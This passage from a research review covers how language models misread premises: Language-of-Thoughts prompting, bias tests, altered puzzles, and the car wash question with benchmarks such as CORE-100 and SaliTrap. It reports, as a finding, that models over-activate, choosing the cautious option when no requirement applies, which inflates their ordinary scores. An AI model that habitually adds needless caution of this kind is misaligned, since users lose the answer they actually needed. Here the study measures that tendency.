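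The first step works only if "misreading" includes every case in which the model gets at least one premise wrong. The formula in the 2025 version covers only cases in which it gets both wrong, and mistakenly compares the first premise with the true value of the second. The formula in the paper's code repository, *LoT* (chxliou, 2026), corrects this by treating the premises as a single list, which the model misreads if it gets any of them wrong.

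The bound holds whatever causes the misreading, so it cannot show that imbalance is the cause. In the version published in April 2026, Liu and colleagues describe implicit expressions as patterns that occur less often in training, but their formal definition does not mention frequency. According to the repository, a premise is expressed implicitly if another wording would make the model more likely to understand it. Rare phrasings may well fit this definition, but so would any other wording that is hard for a model to understand.

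The example about Bob illustrates the problem, since sentences that introduce a man by name are not unusual. To test the claim, researchers would need to express the same fact in several ways, count how often each phrasing appears in a training corpus, and check whether models misread the rarer ones more often. Liu and colleagues did not count phrasings.

### Echo, Expand and the combined prompt

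If the model misreads premises, a prompt can help it understand each one. Liu and colleagues distinguished two sources of difficulty and wrote an instruction for each. A fact has L-implicitness when its own wording makes it hard to use, and q-implicitness when the surrounding text does.

The Expand instruction, "Let's observe and expand all the relevant information," addresses how the facts are worded. The model elaborates on the facts in new words, and one of the new versions may be easier to use. The Echo instruction, which replaces "expand" with "echo", addresses the text around the facts. The model picks out the relevant facts and repeats them, which separates them from the rest of the prompt.

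The combined method is called Language-of-Thoughts, after the philosophical hypothesis that people think in a mental language. One version is an instruction to expand the relevant information and then echo it. The other reads: "Please observe, expand, and echo all the relevant information based on the question." Both come with a request to think step by step, because understanding the premises does not guarantee sound reasoning from them. The team put the key verbs in bold to help weaker models follow the instruction.

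Any gain from Echo suggests the model had given the facts too little weight. Expand can bring out something the facts imply, but it is riskier because it can also lead the model to add assumptions the prompt does not support.

### WinoControl

Liu and colleagues tested the two instructions on WinoControl, which they built from WinoBias, an older test of gender bias with sentences about people in 40 occupations. In one question, the model has to say who "she" is in the sentence "The manager promoted the housekeeper because she appreciated the dedication." The answer is the manager, and would be the same if the pronoun were "he". The pronoun could grammatically refer to either person, so the model has to understand the situation.

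The team made the questions easier or harder by adding sentences. A strong hint rules out the wrong person, such as a sentence saying that the housekeeper ate fruit because "he" likes it. A weak hint shows only that the right answer is possible, such as a sentence saying that the manager ate fruit because "she" likes it. Distracting sentences use the same pattern but do not help. The table gives GPT-4o mini's accuracy when asked to think step by step, and how many percentage points each instruction changed it.

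| Hint | Distracting sentences | Step by step | With Echo | With Expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0 | 76.3% | +11.4 | +7.8 |
| Strong | 2 | 55.8% | +6.1 | +3.0 |
| Strong | 4 | 54.0% | +7.1 | +2.3 |
| Weak | 0 | 69.2% | +3.5 | +6.3 |
| Weak | 2 | 65.2% | +6.3 | +7.8 |
| Weak | 4 | 59.3% | +8.6 | +4.6 |
| None | 0 | 66.7% | −0.8 | +3.8 |
| None | 2 | 50.8% | −1.3 | +5.8 |
| None | 4 | 48.5% | +3.0 | +5.8 |

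Distracting sentences lowered accuracy at every level of hint. With four of them and no hint, GPT-4o mini did no better than random guessing between the two people. With distracting sentences present, the weak hint helped more than the strong one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the distracting sentences interfered with the helpful one. The weak hint may also be easier to use because it puts the right person next to the right pronoun, whereas the strong hint requires the model to eliminate the wrong person.

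The results roughly match the theory's predictions. Averaged over the three levels of distraction, Expand beat Echo by 4.8 points with no hint, and Echo beat Expand by 3.8 points with a strong one. The evidence that Echo specifically counteracts distraction is weaker. Echo's largest gain came with no distracting sentences, and with four, its average advantage over Expand was only 2 points.

Longer answers do not explain Echo's gains, since Echo used fewer tokens than the plain request to think step by step. For Expand, the team found no correlation between extra tokens and extra accuracy across the nine settings. However, Expand added about 70 to 90 tokens in every setting, a range too narrow to show whether length matters.

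WinoControl does not test the effect of rare phrasing, because the original sentence is identical in all nine settings. A strong hint adds a new fact rather than rewording one already there. The experiment shows that GPT-4o mini does better with extra evidence and worse with irrelevant text, both of which would be expected whatever phrasings its training data contained.

### Pronouns and stereotypes

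The team also tested the prompts on four models using the original WinoBias questions. The correct answer matches a gender stereotype about occupations in half the questions and goes against it in the other half. The table compares the request to think step by step with the "observe, expand, and echo" version of the combined prompt. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the two halves.

| Model | Accuracy against stereotype, step by step | Accuracy against stereotype, combined | Gap, step by step | Gap, combined |
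|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.6% | 89.9% | 10.6 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.2% | 65.9% | 24.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 80.3% | 80.1% | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.8% | 77.5% | 12.9 | 15.2 |

Only DeepSeek-V3 clearly improved. Llama's gap grew because the prompt helped more on questions that match the stereotype. Liu and colleagues emphasise consistency, which is how often a model picks the same person whether the pronoun is "he" or "she". The combined prompt produced higher consistency than the step-by-step request for all four models, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. Expand alone did even better than the combined prompt for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, but it lowered Llama's consistency by 1.8 points.

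These results point to a different imbalance from the one in the theory. When asked for an immediate answer, GPT-4o mini got 89 per cent right when the correct answer matched the stereotype and 53 per cent when it did not. The sentences in the two groups differ only in the pronoun, so a learned association between occupations and genders can explain the difference, but indirect phrasing alone cannot. In terms of the bound, misreading the story and falling back on the stereotype adds no error when the stereotype gives the right answer.

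### Questions that the text does not answer

BBQ, another test of social bias, includes questions where a model may fill a gap in the text with a stereotype. In one, the narrator sees an old man talking to a much younger man in a park, and the question asks which of them has trouble remembering things. The text doesn't include this information, so the right choice is "cannot answer". An older DeepSeek model, V2.5, chose the old man both when it answered immediately and when it reasoned step by step, because memory problems are more common in old age. With the combined prompt, it noted that the text contained nothing about either man's memory and chose "cannot answer".

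Liu and colleagues used BBQ questions about age, nationality and religion. The table gives average accuracy over the three topics.

| Model | Immediate answer | Step by step | Expand | Echo | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.7% | 87.1% | 89.7% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.3% | 67.9% | 83.0% | 87.3% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 89.8% | 92.4% | 92.1% | 95.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.7% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 89.9% | 87.9% |

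The combined prompt raised every model's average above the step-by-step score, but Echo alone did better than the combined prompt for every model on every topic. Adding Expand made the answers worse, perhaps because it led models to rely on assumptions from outside the text. In one of the team's examples, a model was asked which of two people walking slowly was struggling. With Expand, it relied on "general assumptions about age and physical capability", while with Echo it kept to the text and found no basis for choosing.

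GPT-4o mini improved by 17 points with the combined prompt, far more than any other model. A prompt that told it to rephrase the question and then think step by step raised its average nearly as much, to 83.7 per cent, so most of the gain does not depend on the particular wording of Language-of-Thoughts. The team reports only one accuracy figure for each topic, so it is unclear whether the models read the text more carefully or just became more likely to choose "cannot answer".

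### Alice and her brothers

In the Alice problem, Alice has, say, three brothers and two sisters, and the task is to work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister, but models often answer two. The prompt implies that Alice counts as a sister but never states it, so the problem is a natural test for Expand. Liu and colleagues used 200 versions, varying the numbers and whether the brothers or the sisters were mentioned first.

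| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Step by step | 99.5% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| Expand | 99.5% | 6.5% | 66.5% | 8.5% |
| Echo | 97.5% | 3.0% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| Expand, then echo | 99.0% | 6.5% | 52.5% | 16.5% |
| Observe, expand and echo | 100.0% | 8.5% | 40.5% | 11.5% |

Expand beat Echo for all four models, as the theory predicts. For Qwen2, Expand raised accuracy from 9 to 66.5 per cent, and adding Echo reduced the gain. But for Llama, neither combined prompt did as well as the plain request to think step by step, and Echo alone nearly eliminated correct answers. The plain request was enough for DeepSeek-V3. The code repository lists an average gain of 8.3 points across the four models for the last prompt in the table, but nearly all of it comes from Qwen2.

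The 200 versions are also one problem with different numbers. If a prompt leads a model to count Alice as a sister, the model can get almost every version right, so the large differences between prompts are weak evidence of how the prompts would affect answers to other problems. The test included no reasoning models.

### Wider tests

Liu and colleagues also compared the combined prompt with a step-by-step request on eight general reasoning tests, using six models. Of the 46 combinations with both scores reported, the combined prompt did better in 37, worse in 8 and equally well in one. Many of the differences were under 2 points. Larger models tended to gain more, which the team attributes to their ability to follow instructions better. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 21.3 to 18.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues accept that better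 prompts alone cannot close the gap and that Expand may sometimes make a bias worse.

The largest gains came on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 23 to 42 per cent and GPT-4o mini's from 21 to 37 per cent. But GPQA questions have four options, so the step-by-step scores of 23 and 21 per cent are slightly below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Liu and colleagues took the step-by-step responses from an earlier study and generated only the new ones. Differences in how the two teams ran the models, or in how reliably a program could extract the answers, may account for part of the gain.

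On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which most of these models already did well, the combined prompt never changed a model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points.

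## Familiar-looking problems with a different answer

Most school mathematics problems have the kind of answer their wording suggests. Researchers can change one detail of such a problem so that it still looks familiar but has a different answer. A model that still gives the usual answer has relied on the problem's form instead of its content.

### Altered tasks and puzzles

In an early study of this kind, *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 tasks that each use the same method as a familiar task but change one of its usual assumptions. In one, the model adds numbers in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, so 25 + 36 makes 62. Another uses a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and a third swaps the knights and bishops in chess. GPT-4 and three other models beat random guessing on most of the altered tasks,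 but did much worse than on the originals. The team also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that the models had understood each new rule.

People would also find base 9 harder, but later studies avoid this objection by making the altered problem easier than the original. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, edited 97 well-known puzzles until the answers were obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, though proving it takes some mathematics. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

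In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed a condition in each of 158 short problems in Chinese, most at primary-school level. In one, two cars start 300 km apart and drive away from each other instead of towards each other, and the model has to say when they will meet. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

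| Altered problems | Model | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| School problems with a changed condition | DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% |
| School problems with a changed condition | o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% |
| Puzzles made trivial | o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Puzzles made trivial | o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| Riddles without the trick | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Riddles without the trick | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
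| Riddles without the trick | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop on 149 variants of 25 logic puzzles. Models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the variants.

The effect of extra reasoning is unclear. Reasoning models did better than most others on the trivial puzzles, but no better on the altered school problems. Fascendini and colleagues tested all nine of their models with extended reasoning off and asked for a one-sentence explanation, so the scores may understate what the newer models can do. The nine models averaged 84.9 per cent on the riddles and 50.7 per cent on the altered versions. The 100 people who took the same test did better on the altered versions, scoring 80.5 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent on the riddles.

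A model might also mistake the changed detail for a typo and answer the question it thinks the user meant. To test this, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and should be read literally. The average drop shrank only from 52 to 47 points, so assumed typos explain little of it.

Two further tests suggest that memory of the famous originals causes many of the errors. Malek and colleagues gave 64 of their easy puzzles a new setting, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans. Every model did better on the reworded puzzles, with GPT-4o rising from 33 to 52 per cent and o3 from 75 to 80.

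Fascendini and colleagues showed each model the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. For each standard deviation increase in the accuracy of recall, the odds of solving the original riddle rose by 43 per cent and the odds of solving the altered version fell by 24 per cent. But a model that has memorised a riddle can still solve the altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly, yet their scores on the altered riddles differed by more than 50 points.

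### The car wash question

The best-known problem of this kind is an everyday question rather than an edited puzzle. In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chat assistants, "I want to wash my car", added that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all said to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question states the distance but not this requirement.

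In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model through Opper, a company that provides access to many developers' models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first run, 42 chose "walk". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models. Another 15 were right at least once, and 33 were never right.

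The wrong answers typically said that walking such a short distance saves fuel and is better for the environment. Some models almost recognized that the car had to be at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, suggested walking there and then driving the car through, although the car would still be at home.

A model could answer correctly without noticing the requirement. Perplexity's Sonar model chose "drive" on the first run, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In all ten later runs it made the same argument but chose "walk".

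Wunderlich also had the survey company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question, with the same two options. Only 71.5 per cent chose "drive", a lower rate than seven of the models achieved over ten runs. Some people probably answered carelessly, but an error rate of 28.5 per cent on such an easy question suggests that the question is also partly ambiguous. Someone might assume, for instance, that the car is already at the car wash, or that the user wants to go and book a wash. People did not have to give reasons, so their answers don't show whether they were careless or read the question differently.

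The question also became less useful as a test once it was famous. On a later page where Opper collected models' answers, one model justified driving by citing the models that had passed the published test. But the blogger chorrocks reports in *The Carwash Test, Part II* that most systems still failed a small follow-up test. To measure the underlying weakness, researchers needed many questions of the same kind and a way to tell whether a model was responding to the requirement.

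### How distance and the requirement combine

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, began by measuring how distance affects the decision. They used seven models with downloadable weights, which let them read the exact probability of each answer. After each question they added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

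This is the log-odds of walking. A positive score favours walking and a negative score favours driving.

The team varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, distance would not matter, and its car wash curve would be flat and below zero. If the need for the car were just one more consideration, the curve would fall with distance like the coffee shop curve, but from a lower starting point.

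The results matched the second pattern. The two curves had similar shapes for all seven models, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. Within each model, the requirement lowered the car wash curve by a roughly constant amount, which averaged between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Average shift | Distance at which it first favours driving to the car wash |
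|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

Converting the scores back to odds shows why the models fail. Qwen3-32B favours walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away by about 4,400 to 1. A shift of −2.9 multiplies the odds of driving by about 18, which is far too little to overcome that preference. The need for the car should decide the answer, but the model treats it as moderate evidence.

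GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. It reached the right answer because it favoured walking to the nearby coffee shop by only 2.5 to 1. Its response to the requirement was weaker than Qwen3-32B's, with a shift of −2.5, equivalent to a clue of about 12 to 1.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern for filling a tank at a petrol station and replacing a tyre at a tyre shop. Across all three errands, with six phrasings each, GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving on 16 of 18 prompts, while the other six models did so on 9 of 108 combined. Another test varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not provide the service needed. The curves again had similar shapes, but they shifted far enough that five of six models chose correctly at every price. A model can therefore give the right answer even when the requirement only adds to the other considerations.

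The error is that six of the seven curves are above zero at short distances. The slope itself need not be an error, because a model that allows for some chance that the car is already at the car wash should become surer of driving as the distance grows.

The method also measures an immediate answer, because the added word prevents the model from reasoning first. In Wunderlich's test, where the models had to give a reason, GPT-OSS-120B chose "drive" only once in ten runs. The curves show how distance and the requirement affect a model's first response, which may differ from the advice it would give a user.

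### Which requirements models miss

To find out how common such errors are, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts. Each main scenario has an unstated requirement and a feature that suggests the wrong answer, such as a short distance, a low price, a quick method or a shop whose name sounds right. The team ran each prompt ten times on each of 14 models. The table gives average accuracy on the 142 main scenarios.

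| Kind of requirement | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be present | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| The means must be able to do the job | A person on foot cannot carry a sofa | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 93.3% |
| The business must offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| The steps or timing must work | The shop may be closed | 81.7% |

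Presence requirements were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6 per cent on them and Llama 4 Scout 29.4 per cent, though Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 91.1 per cent. Models also did better when the misleading feature was weaker, for example when the car wash was two miles away instead of 50 metres. On 19 scenarios with three versions each, average accuracy was 70 per cent with the strongest misleading feature, 76 per cent with the intermediate one and 84 per cent with the weakest.

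HOB also includes 141 versions in which the requirement no longer applies, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Average accuracy on these was only 73.9 per cent, so some correct answers on the main scenarios may have come from a tendency to choose the cautious option.

HOB cannot confirm this because rewriting the problems changed more than the requirement. The original and rewritten versions differed in length by ten words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs the team checked were similar enough for a fair comparison.

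The grading may also have been at fault. HOB uses a language model as its grader and gives it a description of the requirement. In a separate test, the team had GPT-5.4 grade answers to questions where the requirement had been removed. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong when the grading instructions still described the requirement, but made no errors when the instructions gave only the question and the right answer.

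### Scoring questions in pairs

The solution is to ask each question in two versions, one where the requirement applies and one where it does not, and to score them together. Let p<sub>A</sub> be how often a model chooses the action that meets the requirement when it applies, and p<sub>R</sub> how often it chooses the same action after the researchers remove the requirement. The selectivity S is the difference between the two, and the paired score converts it to the scale of ordinary accuracy:

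S = p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>R</sub>

paired score = ½ × [p<sub>A</sub> + (1 − p<sub>R</sub>)] = (1 + S) ÷ 2

Suppose the requirement applies when the user wants to wash the car but not when the user wants to buy a gift card. The ordinary score counts only the question about washing the car, so it equals p<sub>A</sub>.

| Behaviour | p<sub>A</sub> (ordinary score) | p<sub>R</sub> | S | Paired score |
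|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "drive" | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Always says "walk" | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| Drives only when the car must be there | 100% | 0% | 1 | 100% |

A model that always says "drive" gets a perfect score under ordinary scoring, even though its answer doesn't depend on why the user is going. On paired questions it scores 50 per cent, no better than a model that always says "walk" or guesses at random.

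A model can make two kinds of error on a pair. Over-activation is acting on a requirement that does not apply, and its rate is p<sub>R</sub>. Under-activation is missing a requirement that does apply, and its rate is 1 − p<sub>A</sub>. The original car wash error is under-activation. The difference between the two scores depends on which error is more common:

ordinary score − paired score = ½ × (over-activation − under-activation)

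The paired score measures whether a model responds to the requirement and gives both errors equal weight, although their consequences can differ. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while walking to the car wash leaves the car dirty. A user who cares mainly about getting the job done might therefore prefer a model that errs towards over-activation.

### CORE-100

Li and colleagues built a second benchmark, CORE-100, from 100 pairs of problems. The two problems in each pair differ by a very small edit, and their lengths differ by at most two words. In one pair, they replaced "couch" with "lamp", which made the object light enough to carry.

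Claude drafted the scenarios, and human raters determined the right answers. Five people rated each version, and at least four had to prefer the same action for the scenario to be kept. Two more people checked that only the intended fact had changed. Of the 141 candidates, 100 are in the benchmark.

The rejected scenarios include A1-001, which is the car wash question in HOB. It failed the human check even after a rewrite. The team does not say which version caused the failure, so this does not prove that the original question is ambiguous, but it is consistent with the mixed answers in the Rapidata survey.

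Ten models answered each question seven times, choosing between two labelled options so that no grader had to interpret the answers. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | p<sub>A</sub> | p<sub>R</sub> | Selectivity | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
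| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

GPT-5.4 met the requirement in 92 per cent of trials where the requirement applied, but chose the same action in 31 per cent of trials where it did not apply. The model's selectivity is therefore 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its paired score is 1.61 ÷ 2, or about 81 per cent. It would have scored 11 points higher on an ordinary test.

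All ten models over-activated more often than they under-activated, so each model's ordinary score was 4 to 11 points higher than its paired score. Pairing also changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect ordinary score but ranked fourth on the paired score, because it usually chose the cautious action in both versions of 19 scenarios.

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. But the human figure is probably too high, because the same ratings were used to decide which scenarios to keep. A new group of people would probably disagree with the chosen answers more often.

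Models again missed presence requirements most often. Averaged over all ten models, p<sub>A</sub> was 0.73 for presence and at least 0.92 for every other kind. GPT-5.4 met presence requirements in 47 per cent of trials and Llama 4 Scout in 28 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always met them. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models chose "drive" in only 46 per cent of trials. Over-activation was about equally common for all five kinds of requirement.

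The team also added a clause stating the requirement, such as one saying the couch was too heavy to carry. Compared with an irrelevant clause of similar length, this raised accuracy most for the models that had missed the most requirements: 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. No other model gained more than 7 points.

### BrainBench and SaliTrap

Two other benchmarks from 2026 cover more kinds of question but do not use pairs. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions in 20 categories, including whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an office across the street. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 39.7 per cent. The rental car question belongs to one of the two hardest categories, which had an average score of 40 per cent. Each category has only five questions, so the category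 averages are rough.

Extended thinking raised the overall scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by only about 3 points, and it lowered scores in some categories. GPT-5.4 lost 27 points on simple physics questions. Tang suggests that a model's first intuition is sometimes right and that further reasoning can lead it to a wrong answer.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder items. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each includes numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. A model succeeds if it points out the problem and does not carry out the request.

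| Model | Success on SaliTrap |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, did better than earlier versions but still failed about half the items. These figures do not show how often models make such errors in ordinary use, because the team kept rewriting the requests and selected ones that a strong reasoning model had failed.

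Only two of the 12 models did worse than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SaliTrap, although it was the most selective model on CORE-100. The difference in format probably explains much of this. CORE-100 gives the right action as one of two options, while SaliTrap requires a model to object to a request without any hint that it can. SaliTrap also doesn't include matching requests that are possible to fulfill, so it doesn't measure how often a model objects when nothing is wrong.

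Models often identified the problem but went ahead anyway, as GLM-5.1 did on 44 per cent of the items. The team took cases like these from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. The models then answered correctly in more than 90 per cent of the cases they had failed. In those cases, they had the relevant fact but had not used it.

### The missing link to training frequency

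None of these studies counted how often anything appears in a training corpus, so the link between the errors and imbalanced data is an inference. Tang argues that models have learned from "millions of examples" that walking is the sensible choice for short trips. This is plausible because most short trips that people write about probably don't require bringing a car. But no one has searched a corpus for questions about walking or driving, or measured how often the trip requires bringing something along.

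The decision curves show that models strongly associate short distances with walking, but not where the association came from. It could also have come from preference training, if human raters favoured advice that saves fuel and protects the environment.

Another possible cause is the wording of the prompt, which mentions the distance but leaves out the requirement. Stating the requirement helped the models that had missed it in CORE-100, and the models did worse on SaliTrap as requests included more distracting figures. Both results support this explanation, and neither depends on what was common in the training text, though imbalance could make a model more vulnerable to such wording.

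The evidence is stronger for the altered puzzles, where rewording a puzzle improved the answers and memorising a riddle predicted errors on its altered version. These results show that the models had learned particular texts, and models are more likely to learn a text that appears often. But a model's ability to recite a riddle is only a rough sign of how common the riddle was, and it doesn't show how often similar questions had literal answers.

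A direct test would follow the design of the knowledge overshadowing experiments. Researchers would train several models on text about short trips, changing only the share of trips that require taking the vehicle, and compare the models' decision curves. If imbalance is the cause, then as that share rises, the preference for walking should weaken or the shift produced by the requirement should grow.

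## Prompts that make the model state the goal and conditions first

On CORE-100, the benchmark of paired problems about unstated requirements, the models that missed the most requirements did better when the prompt stated them. But a user who knows which requirement to state has already solved the problem, so researchers have tried prompts that lead the model to state the requirement before it answers.

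### How written text becomes evidence

A model predicts each token from the text before it, including what it has already written. If it starts its answer to the car wash question with "the car must be at the car wash", that sentence influences every later token, including the choice between "walk" and "drive".

Stating the goal and conditions first adds no information, because the model infers them from the question, but it can help if the model would otherwise give an unstated requirement too little weight.

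Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide the process into two stages: writing the reasoning, and predicting an answer from the question and the reasoning together. Adding up every text the model might write gives:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose a model answers "drive" 95 per cent of the time after writing that the car must be at the car wash, and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. The table compares three invented prompts on two errands, washing the car and buying a gift card there. Selectivity is the difference between the last two percentages.

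| Prompt | Writes the requirement, washing | Writes the requirement, gift card | Says "drive", washing | Says "drive", gift card | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 20% | 0% | 23% | 5% | 0.18 |
| Instruction that works as intended | 90% | 10% | 86% | 14% | 0.72 |
| Instruction that always prompts the requirement | 90% | 80% | 86% | 77% | 0.09 |

Both instructions raise accuracy on the original question from 23 to 86 per cent. But one of them makes the model recommend driving for almost any errand, which shows only in its answers to the gift card question.

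Stating a requirement can also change a model's internal activations in a way that affects its answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, ran two models on questions that stated the requirement and saved the activations at one layer. They then inserted these activations while the model processed the same question without the statement. This raised the log-odds of the right answer from 1.4 to 7.8 in Qwen3-14B but barely changed them in GPT-OSS-20B. Including the statement in the prompt still raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 77 to 94 per cent, so it must affect that model's answers by some other route.

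### The wording of the prompts

Li and colleagues, the team behind CORE-100, tested four instructions, each placed before the question.

| Method | Wording | What it might produce for the car wash |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "Think step by step about the question before giving your final answer." | A comparison of travel times, or the need for the car |
| Precondition listing | "list the necessary conditions that must be true" for the user to reach the goal | The car must be at the car wash |
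| Goal decomposition | "decompose the stated goal into the discrete steps or resources it requires" | Take the car there, then wash it |
| Counterfactual check | Suppose that "the most salient resource or place" is missing, then check whether the answer still works | Without the car, there is nothing to wash |

A plain request for a chain of thought doesn't specify what to reason about, so a model can reason carefully about how long the walk takes. The other instructions direct the model to reason about the goal or what the goal depends on.

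STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result) is a standard way to structure answers in job interviews. Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, noticed that an interview-coaching system whose prompt included STAR had answered the car wash question correctly, and tried to find which part of the prompt was responsible. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives the wording of the four steps. The last column shows answers that would lead to the right choice.

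| Step | Question in the prompt | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | "What is the actual situation being described?" | The user has a dirty car, 100 metres from a car wash. |
| Task | "What needs to be accomplished?" | Get the car to the car wash. |
| Action | "What action achieves the task given the situation?" | Drive it there. |
| Result | "What outcome does this action produce?" | The car gets washed. |

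### Six prompts for one question

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six different system prompts, instructions a developer places before the user's message. Jo ran each prompt 20 times and used a program to search the responses for phrases that recommended walking or driving. The intervals below are exact 95 per cent intervals calculated from Jo's counts.

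| System prompt | Chose "drive" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 to 17% |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0% | 0 to 17% |
| Role and facts about the user | 30% | 12 to 54% |
| Role and STAR | 85% | 62 to 97% |
| Role, STAR and facts | 95% | 75 to 100% |
| Role, STAR, facts and background documents | 100% | 83 to 100% |

The facts included the model of the user's car and that it was parked in the driveway at home, yet the language model still usually recommended walking. STAR supplied no facts and did much better (p = 0.001).

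Jo attributes another 10 points to the facts and the last 5 to the background documents. Those gains are two trials and one trial out of 20, so they could easily be due to chance.

Longer answers do not explain STAR's success. The median response took 7.9 seconds with STAR and 7.6 seconds with the role alone, but the role alone produced no correct answers. With no system prompt, the median was 4.6 seconds.

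The successes and failures with STAR differed in the Task line. In all 17 successes, the line was mainly about the car, as in "Get your car to the car wash". In all three failures, it was about the person. Jo gives "Get yourself and your car to the car wash efficiently" as an example of a wording that leaves room for walking. It mentions the car too, but makes the task about how the person should travel.

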